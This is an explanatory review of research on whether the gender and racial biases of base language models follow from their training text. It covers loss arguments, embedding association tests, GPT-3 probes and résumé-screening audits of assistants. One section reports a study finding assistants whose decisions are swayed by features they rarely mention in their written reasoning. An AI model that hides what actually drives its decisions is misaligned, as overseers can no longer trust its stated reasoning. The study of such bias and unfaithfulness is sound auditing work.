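# Whether the gender and racial bias of pretrained language models can be predicted from the text they learn from

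## What a base model is and what counts as bias

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. Laboratories train these models on enormous collections of human writing, most of it from the web. Because people wrote that text in societies that treated women and racial minorities unequally, many researchers have expected the models to reflect the same inequalities, and to reflect more of them when the text is old. Testing this requires care with two terms. "Language model" can mean either a raw text predictor or the assistant that a company makes from it, and "bias" can mean either what a model associates with a group of people or which people it picks.

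### How a base model is made

A developer first assembles a corpus, the collection of text the model will learn from, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that the token that actually came next gets slightly more probability. This process lowers the average of −log P(next token | preceding tokens) over the corpus. The average is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If "she" follows a certain kind of sentence about nurses nine times in ten, the best prediction gives "she" a probability of 0.9, and a probability closer to even makes the model a worse predictor. Most forecasts of bias start from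 this link between the frequencies in the text and the model's probabilities.

A base model is the result of pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its Olmo models, so outsiders can see its proportions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected mathematics, code and question-answering text, then another 50 or 100 billion tokens to help the model handle long documents. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the previous generation's pretraining corpus, which had about 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95 percent of them from the web. The word "base" is less clear-cut for Olmo 3, because its midtraining mix deliberately includes instructions and worked-out reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. The base model has still only learned to predict text, but some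 of that text already resembles the output of an assistant.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into three kinds of training: on example answers, on judgements that one answer is better than another, and on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Post-training uses much less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the amount for Olmo 3 at 45 billion tokens, less than one percent of the number used in pretraining.

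The change in behaviour is still large. Lambert compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gives the name George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute made from the same base model, gives Bush's name and dates of office in two sentences and stops.

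Giving a base model instructions can work even less well. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) shows the base version of a small model, Ministral 3 8B, responding to "List three causes of World War I." with user names, ID numbers and posting times, as if from a homework-help site, without listing any causes. A researcher who wants to know what a base model associates with women therefore learns little by asking it, and usually examines its probabilities instead.

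### Two kinds of bias

For forecasting purposes, bias is a systematic difference in a model's output by gender or race that recurs across many prompts. A difference can count as bias whether or not it is accurate or harmful. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) lists three statistically true facts about nurses in America: they work in healthcare, they often wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Only the last would be an improper basis for guessing which guest at a party is the nurse, but nothing in next-token training distinguishes it from the other two.

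A stereotyped association is a model's tendency to find a trait, job or pronoun more likely for one group than for another. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) uses the sentence "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys". A model shows the association if it gives "soft" a higher probability than "determined". A candidate preference is a tendency to choose one person over an equally qualified person of another group. If a man and a woman submit the same loan application and the model approves the woman's more often, it has a candidate preference for women.

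A model that links engineering with men will not necessarily choose men as engineers, because the association may lie only in how it ranks occupations relative to one another. It can treat nursing as more female than engineering and still pick women for both. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in fiction. The study had ten assistants write story openings about people in 106 occupations, with 75 stories per occupation. Women were the main characters far more often than their share of the workforce would predict. Yet the models' ranking of occupations from most male to most female agreed well with the ranking from human ratings of stereotypes (Kendall's tau ran from 0.46 to 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones). The study tested how models write characters, not how they choose candidates, so it shows only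 that a model can write more women overall and still rank occupations in a stereotypical order.

In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) measured both kinds of bias in the same six decision models, which return probabilities for fixed options such as yes and no so that other software can act on the answer. On the gender items of StereoSet, all six preferred the stereotyped sentence in 64 to 77 percent of cases. Havinga also gave them 70 yes/no decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, and changed only the person's stated gender, age and race. Five of the six gave women a higher probability of the favourable answer than men. The gap was small, at most 1.5 percentage points on average. For the sixth, Liquid AI's d1, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

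d1 had a clear stereotyped association but no detectable candidate preference, while the other five showed conventional stereotypes about women and slightly favoured them. None of the six had a preference without a stereotype, though the definitions allow it. Havinga's results establish that the two biases are separable, but they don't show how base models behave, because decision models have had training beyond pretraining.

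### How researchers test for each

The oldest of these measurements use word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that represents a word. A program learns the lists from a corpus so that words used in similar contexts, such as "doctor" and "physician", get similar numbers. Researchers use the similarity between two lists to measure how closely the corpus associates the two words. Nadeem and colleagues describe the two classic uses. In 2016 Bolukbasi and co-workers completed analogies by doing arithmetic on the lists and got "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse". In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares how close two sets of names are to two sets of attributes. Male names were closer to career words than female names were, and African-American names were closer to unpleasant words than European-American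 names were. The method can also detect links between words that never appear together because, as Resnik explains, two words can become similar when both appear with a third.

Base models need tests that use whole sentences. For StereoSet, American crowdworkers wrote a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless way to complete or follow a sentence. The meaningless option, such as "fish" in the girls-and-boys sentence, checks that the model can handle English at all. Five other workers classified each item, and Nadeem and colleagues kept those on which at least three agreed. The finished set has 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion. A model's stereotype score is the percentage of items in which it gives the stereotyped option a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one. A score of 50 means no overall leaning, and 100 means that the model favors the stereotype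 in every item.

CrowS-Pairs, the other common set, also compares a stereotyped sentence with a near-identical partner. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence in which Italy is full of either "lazy" or "diligent" people. To compare two sentences, researchers add up the log-probabilities of each sentence's tokens, usually dividing by length so that the longer sentence is not at a disadvantage. This method works on models that cannot yet converse because they don't have to answer a question. Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, a test made up of questions about two people, with "unknown" as an answer option. Models early in pretraining often failed to produce a valid answer, even after five worked examples. Scores on all these sets can change with the choice and wording of items.

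Pronoun tests have only a few possible answers, whereas a stereotype can be expressed in countless ways. In *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, Chen, C R and colleagues (2022) give a model a text such as "I have a friend who is a firefighter" and measure the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" as the next word. The share for women is P(female) / (P(male) + P(female) + P(other)), and the other shares are calculated the same way. Their benchmark, OccuGender, combines 50 templates with 40 jobs, 20 from among the most male-dominated and 20 from among the most female-dominated in American employment statistics. Every job appears in every template, so a template that happens to suggest a woman is used with all the jobs, not just one.

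Researchers usually test candidate preference with a pair of résumés that differ only in the name. Economists developed the method to study human employers, by sending out matched fictitious applications and counting replies. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) applies it to five models in a Japanese setting and reports higher scores for candidates with female names than for identically qualified candidates with male names. Since a name can also suggest class or age, some researchers state the group explicitly. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) add a line to each résumé giving the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Their paired candidates also differ in qualifications, so they use a regression to estimate separately the effect of each attribute, such as being a woman or having an extra year of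 education.

Researchers usually express results of this kind as a discrimination ratio, which is the selection rate of one group divided by that of the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. They often report the ratio's logarithm, where 0 means equal treatment and +0.10 means the first group is chosen about 10 percent more often.

### Four forecasts

The belief that models inherit the bias of their text bundles together four claims, and evidence can support one while counting against another.

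The most basic forecast is that a model's associations will follow the stereotypes in its corpus. In the strongest version, Resnik argues that harmful bias is unavoidable because a language model's whole purpose is to match the distribution of human text, which stereotypes help shape. The forecast would fail if base models showed no overall preference for stereotyped sentences (a score near 50 on paired-sentence tests), or if their choice of pronouns did not depend on the job.

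A bolder claim is that a model's choices will favour men and White people. This requires a further inference, from what the text associates with a group to how the model treats a member of it. It also depends on which human behaviour the model is supposed to copy. Wang and colleagues use a review of 169 experiments with human employers as their benchmark. Black applicants received 32 percent fewer positive responses than equally qualified White ones, a discrimination ratio of 0.68, while women received 4 percent more than men. A model that copied recent employers exactly would therefore favour White applicants, as the claim predicts, but would favour women over men. At least one assistant does show the predicted pattern. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen models, and only OpenAI's older GPT-3.5-turbo favoured male candidates, by 1.9 percentage points. It was also the only one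 to favour White candidates.

Another, numerical claim is that a model's skew for each word will follow that word's counts in the corpus. If "nurse" occurs near "she" more often than "surgeon" does, the model should favour "she" more for nurses than for surgeons, and by a predictable amount. Researchers measure co-occurrence by counting how often two words appear close together, usually correcting for how common each word is (pointwise mutual information). Yahia and colleagues conjecture that stereotypes are simply frequent co-occurrences, which a model picks up as it learns the language. But a model could reproduce all the familiar stereotypes without matching this prediction, because counts of word pairs miss indirect links through third words.

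The last claim is that older text should produce a stronger bias, or one that points in a different direction. Its usual support is a remark by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, quoted by Resnik, that text corpora contain "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". That finding is about modern text, so applying it to older text is an extrapolation. The two versions of the claim also need different evidence. If old books express today's stereotypes more strongly, a model trained on them should score higher on StereoSet, but if they express different stereotypes, its score could fall. Office clerks, for instance, were mostly men in the middle of the nineteenth century and mostly women by the middle of the twentieth. A model that learned from Victorian text to associate clerks strongly with men would look unbiased, or biased in the opposite direction, on items that American crowdworkers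 wrote around 2020.

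## The case that base models inherit the bias of their text

The argument for expecting a base model to share the stereotypes of its corpus starts from the fact that pretraining minimises the model's error in predicting that corpus. It applies to any program that learns by predicting human text, whatever the attitudes of the people who build it.

### Why copying the skew lowers the loss

Suppose that in some corpus the words "the engineer said that" come before "he" in 80 cases out of 100 and before "she" in the other 20. Let q be the probability that the model gives to "he", so that "she" gets 1 − q. The average loss, meaning the average of −log P for the word that actually came next, is therefore

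L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), which equals zero only when q is 0.8. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this point is the minimum. A few values show the cost of missing it:

| Probability given to "he" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.640 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 |

A model that gives the two pronouns equal probability predicts this text less well than one that matches the skew, and so does a model that exaggerates the skew. Training pushes both towards 0.8. More generally, if a share p of the cases continue with "he", the loss is lowest at q = p.

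The 80-to-20 skew appears only where the context leaves the person's gender open, and in a longer passage the earlier words often reveal it. After "Maria, the engineer, said that", nearly every continuation in a corpus would be "she", and a good model will predict "she" too. The 80 percent is also a share of sentences, which may differ from the share of men among engineers. Many of the sentences in a bias test appear nowhere in the corpus, so the model has to extrapolate from similar ones, and only experiments can show how it will do that.

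### Prejudice as part of meaning

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) wrote in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* that AI which draws on human language "will inevitably inherit human-like prejudices". They expected this even if the algorithm itself was unbiased, because "bias is the regularities discovered".

Their reasoning starts from a theory of meaning, which Bryson (2016) described as the idea that a word has no meaning beyond the way people use it. On this theory, a program that learns the word "nurse" from usage picks up its link with women in the same way as its link with hospitals. In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the draft, Narayanan concluded that removing bias from a model's representation of language "necessarily harms meaning".

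The computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected in a comment under the post. He accepted that "doctor" correlates with maleness but didn't see maleness as part of the word's meaning, and he suspected that the slogan "bias is meaning" was true only by definition. Bryson conceded that calling all bias meaning might go too far, but held that a term's meaning is the set of expectations people have for its use. This dispute matters for removing a bias without damaging the model, but less for forecasting, because the correlation helps a program predict the next word whether or not it is part of the meaning of "doctor".

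Another reader pointed out that an article complaining about the association between men and programming would probably strengthen it, since the article puts the same words together. That is a fair description of methods that only count neighbouring words. A language model uses whole passages, so it can also learn that such sentences belong in critical articles, but the article still adds to the text in which the two ideas occur together.

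By 2019 it was natural to start from the expectation that language models inherit the bias of their text. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) introduced this as something "one could easily hypothesise" from the existence of biases in human language.

### Human biases in word embeddings

The evidence for the 2016 claim came from word embeddings. The version published in *Science*, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), dropped "necessarily" from the title but kept the experiments.

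They modelled their method on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use on people. Participants pair concepts as fast as they can. Most are quicker to pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than to do the reverse, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of association. The Word Embedding Association Test replaces speed with cosine similarity, a number that is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For a word w and two sets of attribute words A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words, the association is

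s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over the words a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over the words b in B.

A positive value means that w is closer to the pleasant words. To compare two groups of target words, such as flowers and insects, the researchers subtract the second group's average s from the first's and divide by the standard deviation of s across both groups. This effect size can be at most 2. They then reassign the target words to the two groups at random and count how often this produces a larger difference.

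Caliskan and her co-authors applied this to GloVe, a ready-made set of embeddings computed from 840 billion tokens of web text. They used the psychologists' own word lists, leaving out some names that were too rare in the corpus. These are the effect sizes for people and for the embeddings:

| Association | People | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
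| Musical instruments with pleasant words, weapons with unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European-American names with pleasant words, African-American names with unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics with male words, arts with female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science with male words, arts with female | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental disease with temporary, physical disease with permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
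| Young people's names with pleasant words, old people's with unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The embeddings matched the direction of the human result in every case. The two columns don't share a scale, because one measures variation among people and the other variation among words. The career-and-family row therefore doesn't show that web text is more than twice as stereotyped as the people who took the test. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also ran the tests on word2vec embeddings trained on Google News, a different program and corpus, and again found large effects.

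A high score can give a misleading picture of the text. *ML-EAT* (2024) examined the separate similarities behind the score of 1.21 for young and old people's names and found that both sets were associated with pleasantness. The score means that the association was stronger for young names, not that old names were associated with unpleasantness. The scores are also a weak guide to the strength of human biases. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) found only a moderate relationship between predictions of this kind and people's results on existing Implicit Association Tests, with a correlation of 0.26 in one comparison. An embedding can get the direction of each bias right and still rank the biases poorly by strength.

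The comparison with employment is more impressive. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupation words by how much closer they were to female words than to male ones, then compared the scores with the percentage of women in each occupation in American labour statistics for 2015. The correlation was 0.90. For first names that both men and women use, the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census. GloVe was trained only on web text, so any information it had about these statistics came from that text. But a correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so it could have been just as high if the embeddings had made every occupation look more male than it was.

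Other kinds of text contain similar stereotypes. Charlesworth and Banaji (2021) examined more than 65 million words from conversation, books, films and television, including children's speech. They found consistent gender stereotypes across these sources, both in specific associations, such as those linking gender with work or home, and across more than 300 occupations.

Embeddings demonstrate inherited bias clearly. A program computes them directly from counts of nearby words, so the corpus is the only possible source of their associations. Unlike base models, though, embeddings such as GloVe give each word a single list of numbers, whatever its context, and cannot continue a sentence.

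### Gender and race in GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, reported an early large-scale test of gender bias in a base model. The researchers put 388 occupations into openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probability of a male word coming next with that of a female word. Male words were more likely for 83 percent of the occupations. They were much more likely for bankers, legislators, masons and sheriffs, while female words were more likely for midwives, nurses, receptionists and housekeepers.

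To summarise the skew, the researchers averaged log(P(female) / P(male)) over all the occupations, so 0 would mean balance and a negative value means a male lean. The average was −1.11 with no adjective, −1.15 with "incompetent" before the occupation, and −2.14 with "competent", as in "The competent detective was a". If these are natural logarithms, male words were typically about 3 times as likely as female ones in the plain sentence and 8.5 times as likely after "competent". Adding an adjective does not in itself explain the change, since "incompetent" had almost no effect. GPT-3 appears to have associated competence at work with men.

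GPT-3 also described men and women differently. The researchers generated 800 short continuations for each of several openings, such as "She was very", and counted the adjectives and adverbs. "Beautiful" and "gorgeous" were among the words most skewed towards women. The words most skewed towards men were more varied and included "large", "lazy", "fantastic" and "jolly".

To test for racial bias, the researchers used openings such as "The Black man was very" and scored the words that appeared disproportionately with each group from −100 for the most negative to 100 for the most positive. Of the seven models tested, the words associated with Black people scored lowest in five, and those associated with Asian people scored highest in three. The gaps were slightly narrower in the larger models. The researchers had prompted the models to write about race, and they cautioned that a passage about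 slavery uses negative words without being hostile to Black people, so part of the difference may reflect the subjects the models wrote about.

OpenAI's researchers tested whether models of different sizes could identify who a pronoun referred to in sentences about a worker and another person, such as an adviser and the person seeking advice. When the pronoun referred to the worker, the largest model was right more often for female pronouns (81.7 percent) than for male ones (76.7 percent), while most of the smaller models did better with male pronouns. The researchers took this as preliminary evidence that larger models make fewer errors caused by bias. The result fits the loss argument, since a better predictor should rely less on a stereotype when the sentence contains the answer.

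The measured skew also depends on the wording of the test. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports a similar test of DeepMind's model Gopher, with 76 occupations and 28 gendered terms. About 34 percent of the occupations leaned female and the rest male, a smaller majority than in GPT-3. "Doctor" and "scientist" were among 13 occupations close to balance. The bias was much smaller with only the words "male" and "female". The paper found no consistent relationship between bias and model size.

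OpenAI's researchers concluded that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases". Their figures show that GPT-3, a base model, had the conventional associations, as the inheritance argument predicts. But they did not measure the skew in GPT-3's corpus, so they could not check whether the model's probabilities matched the frequencies in its text. Researchers later examined that question for the open models OLMo and Pythia, using corpus counts.

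### Whose views the corpus contains, and from when

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that large collections of internet text overrepresent the views of dominant groups and encode biases that can harm marginalised people. A bigger corpus does not solve this if the same kinds of people write most of it.

In lecture slides, Bender traces how each stage of producing and collecting web text affects whose writing is included. Two thirds of American Reddit users were men, and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Women and girls made up between 8.8 and 15 percent of Wikipedia's contributors. Moderation may drive some people away. Twitter, for example, was more likely to suspend accounts that received death threats than accounts that issued them. Developers collecting web text tend to miss sites with few links to and from other pages, such as blogs.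 They then filter the text with lists of mostly sexual words, which probably also removes discussion from LGBTQ communities.

Another problem is what Bender calls "value lock". A corpus stops changing once its developers collect it, but social views continue to change, so a model can preserve older, less inclusive views and bring them into new uses. One example in the slides is the Black Lives Matter movement, during which people wrote more articles about shootings of Black people, documented earlier events and updated existing articles. A model trained before then would lack this material. News coverage doesn't fully correct the record, because the media favour dramatic events and leave others out.

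A Bertelsmann company blog post attributes value lock to the cost of training, which makes frequent retraining impractical. This part of the argument has weakened because large developers now replace their models often, but newer collections of web text still include many old pages, and new models learn from those too. "Older" text in the warning about value lock usually means text a few years out of date, such as a corpus collected in 2019, rather than Victorian novels.

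In an online discussion of a study in which AI assistants screening résumés favoured women and Black candidates, one participant asked who had ever assumed the opposite. A commenter answered that the companies that tried to remove bias through fine-tuning had assumed it. According to the commenter, people expected base models to absorb the bias of human culture as a whole and so to be "pro-men and likely pro-white", especially since much of that culture is older. The commenter added, "I don't think that expectation was incorrect", and suggested that later training had probably overshot. The study tested assistants, so it could neither confirm nor refute this account of their base models.

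### A recent test of an untuned model

More recent support comes from *SPAGBias* (Su, Lou and colleagues, 2026), which studied the places that models associate with men and women. It covered 62 urban spaces, 43 public, such as bus stops and hospitals, and 19 private, such as kitchens and garages. For each space, the researchers asked models whether men or women were more likely to be found there and compared the probabilities of the two answers. The base version of Meta's Llama 3 8B gave men a much higher probability for every space. After instruction tuning, the model shifted towards women for some spaces, though many of the familiar pairings remained.

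Su and colleagues also looked for the source of such associations in C4, a large public corpus of cleaned web text. For each type of space they took 100,000 documents and counted the sentences that contained both the space and a gendered word, using 15 female words such as "she" and "aunt" and 15 male ones. They divided each count by the number of gendered words of that kind, which gives a rate R for each gender, and then calculated the female share as

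R(women) / (R(women) + R(men)).

A share above one half means the space appears with female words more often than expected from those words' overall frequency. Female words appeared disproportionately with private spaces, and male words with public or traditionally masculine spaces.

This only partly matches the base model, which favoured men even in the home, where the corpus counts associate women. The difference could arise because the counts were divided by the number of gendered words, which removes any general surplus of male words, while the model's probabilities still reflect that surplus. If "he" and "men" are more common than "she" and "women" throughout the text, a model could favour men everywhere but less in kitchens than in garages. Su and colleagues did not test that explanation, and C4 was only a stand-in for Llama 3's own training text.

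The question used in the comparison with the base model also always named men before women. When Su and colleagues reversed the order for the tuned version of Llama 3 8B, its share of "men" answers differed by an average of 55 percentage points from its share under the other wordings. They did not report the same check on the base model, which may have uniformly favored men partly because they were named first. The result is evidence that this model's answers lean male, but weaker evidence that the lean came from the text.

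Associations of this kind also appear after post-training. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), researchers had 22 models, most of them assistants, complete neutral sentences about jobs. Almost all the models overused "she" for typically female occupations and "he" for typically male ones. For the female occupations, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash used "she" in over 45 percent of completions and "he" in less than 4 percent. We would expect this if the associations form in pretraining and later training only partly changes them, but the study did not compare the models with their base versions.

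### From associations to choices

The inheritance argument directly predicts a model's associations, but extending it to choices between people requires a further assumption, which its original proponents made openly. In a field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers and found that applicants with European-American names were 50 percent more likely to get an interview than identical applicants with African-American names. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues later tested the same names in GloVe, assuming that closeness to pleasant words could stand in for an interview invitation. The European-American names were closer, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 on two sets of words. The test involved no résumés or decisions, so it measured only the names' associations.

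Some software turns an association directly into a decision. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe a simple program that rates a film review by adding up how positive each of its words is. If European-American names count as more positive, a review that mentions a European-American actor gets a higher rating than the same review with an African-American actor's name. A language model comparing two applicants can draw on much more than its associations with their names, and its answer also depends on the instructions and the other text in the prompt.

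The same draft gives a reason for doubt, citing a laboratory study by Lee in which people's scores on the Implicit Association Test did not predict how cooperatively they treated others. Narayanan made a similar distinction for machines in the Princeton CITP post, where he proposed leaving a system's representation of language alone and changing "how or whether it acts on that knowledge", much as people can learn not to act on their implicit biases. The 2017 paper warns only that résumé-screening software that absorbs stereotypes may produce prejudiced outcomes.

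Experiments on later models indicate that an association can influence a model's decisions, but can also remain in the model without producing any visible preference. The blog post *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024) summarises work by Bai and co-workers, who asked several models to assign names such as Julia and Ben to words about home and management. The associations predicted the models' choices in related decision tasks. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked inside several open models for representations of a user's competence. Gender, race and socioeconomic status affected these representations even where the models' outputs showed no difference between groups. Altering the representations directly changed the models' behaviour, including in a hiring task.

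The loss argument would apply directly to choices if the corpus recorded many decisions about comparable candidates, because the model would then copy whichever preference those decisions showed. If those decisions resembled the ones employers made in recent field experiments, even a model that copied them perfectly would confirm only the "likely pro-white" half of the commenter's forecast.

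## The case that the direction of bias cannot be read off the text

Most of the assistants released since 2024 that researchers have audited either favour Black applicants or show no clear racial preference, whereas a model that copied recent employers would favour White applicants. Most also favour women. These results count against the forecast that a model's choices will favour men and White people. They conflict less with the forecast about associations, because many of the same assistants still match men and women to stereotypical jobs.

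### Choosing between two CVs

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 AI assistants a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Language models had written the CVs and job descriptions, ten of each for 70 professions. Each assistant received every pair twice, with the names swapped the second time, so a stronger CV helped the man once and the woman once.

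In about 30,700 valid decisions, the assistants chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time, a discrimination ratio of 1.32. All 22 favoured women by a statistically significant margin. They also chose women more often in all 70 professions, although the difference for carpenters was not statistically significant. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label the man received, the preference disappeared. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the women's share to 58.9 percent.

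The preference almost vanished when the assistants rated one CV at a time. An earlier version of the study, *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), gives average ratings of 8.61 out of 10 for men and 8.65 for women. If two CVs are nearly equal, a slight leaning can settle a forced choice, and so can something irrelevant, such as their order. The assistants chose the first candidate 63.5 percent of the time, a larger effect than gender had. The name swap put each gender first equally often, so order cannot explain the preference for women.

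Real applications have produced a similar result. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used applications for teaching posts in a large public school district and found moderate differences by race and gender. According to a partly AI-written Knowledge at Wharton article about research by Tambe, a co-author, 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated women and racial minorities slightly higher than White men, often by a few percentage points. The difference remained when the researchers described the district as predominantly White, and when they removed the interview transcripts and left only the résumés.

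### Adding a real employer to the prompt

Some assistants show almost no preference until the prompt resembles a real job opening. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took real IT résumés, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. In this simple version, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open models.

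The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Making these commercial models write out their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also asked them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The study's headline figure is a gap of up to 12 points, though some combinations of model, context and warning produced gaps of up to 15. Gender gaps were generally smaller than racial ones, and every gap that emerged favoured women or Black candidates.

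Karvonen and Marks suspected that diversity language on Meta's careers page, such as "people from all backgrounds", caused the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted those phrases. The company's name could still have mattered. A reader in an online discussion of the study proposed that the models predicted that screening software at such companies would have this bias. Another replied that a company with a different reputation should then weaken or reverse the effect. This idea remains untested, since the three companies in the study, Meta, General Motors and Palantir, all produced gaps in the same direction. If it is right, the models did learn the preference from text, but from recent writing about large employers and diversity rather than the older record of discrimination against women and Black people.

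Even with names removed, the models favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over candidates in alumni networks at Georgetown or Emory. The researchers also identified patterns in the open models' internal activity that differed between Black and White people and between men and women. Setting these patterns to a midpoint between the groups reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. This is good evidence that the models' internal representations of race and gender helped cause the gaps.

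### An automated search for hidden biases

Most audits test only the biases that their designers already suspect. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for biases. For each of three tasks (hiring, loan approval and university admission), a language model read 30 applications and proposed features that might influence a decision. A model then rewrote applications in two versions, one with more of a feature and one with less. The researchers tested whether each feature changed the decisions of seven assistants, and kept those that changed an assistant's decisions but were rarely used to justify them in its written reasoning.

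Six of the assistants, from four developers, showed 22 significant gender effects, all favouring women, and 21 effects of race, ethnicity or, in one case, religion, all favouring minorities. The gaps ranged from about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. These counts exclude the seventh assistant, Grok 4.1 Fast. Of the 30 features that the search flagged in the other six, 27 did not count for Grok, 10 because it mentioned them in its reasoning and 17 because their effect was not significant.

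The 22 gender effects are not all independent. Four come from Claude Sonnet 4 in hiring alone, because the search included several ways of signalling gender, such as changing a pronoun or a first name. The hiring task also reused résumés from Karvonen and Marks, and its only vacancy was in software engineering. Even so, none of the many tests, across three kinds of decision, showed a preference for men or for the racial majority.

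### From 2023 to 2026

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) is the best evidence of change over time, because assistants from different years answered the same questions. The researchers took 6,006 real entry-level job advertisements in the United States and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each. The profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black name. Each of 14 assistants judged the profiles one at a time, answering only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a telephone interview. Thirteen also judged pairs that differed in gender.

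The table gives results for eight of them in percentage points. A positive number means White or male candidates received more interviews, and an asterisk marks a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

| Assistant | Release | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
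| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

None of the 13 assistants from 2024 or later significantly favoured White candidates. Nine significantly favoured Black candidates, or seven after a correction for the number of tests. Ten of the 12 later assistants in the gender test favoured women, and the other two showed no clear preference.

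GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap of 2.12 points is slightly larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found in a field experiment with 108 large American companies. But GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 91 percent of candidates, so its discrimination ratio is only about 1.02. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's older field experiment, few applicants of either race heard back, so a gap of 3.2 points meant a ratio of 1.5. GPT-3.5-turbo therefore favoured the same race as human employers did, but much less strongly in relative terms. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only about a quarter of candidates, so its gender gap of 5.80 points is a ratio of roughly 1.26 in favour of women.

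The contrast between 2023 and later years depends on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only assistant from 2023 in the audit. The researchers suggest that developers' post-training first pushed models towards favouring minority and female candidates and then, as methods improved, towards neutrality. OpenAI's three models in the table fit that account. GLM-5.1 fits less well, because it is the newest model but has the second-largest gap in favour of Black candidates.

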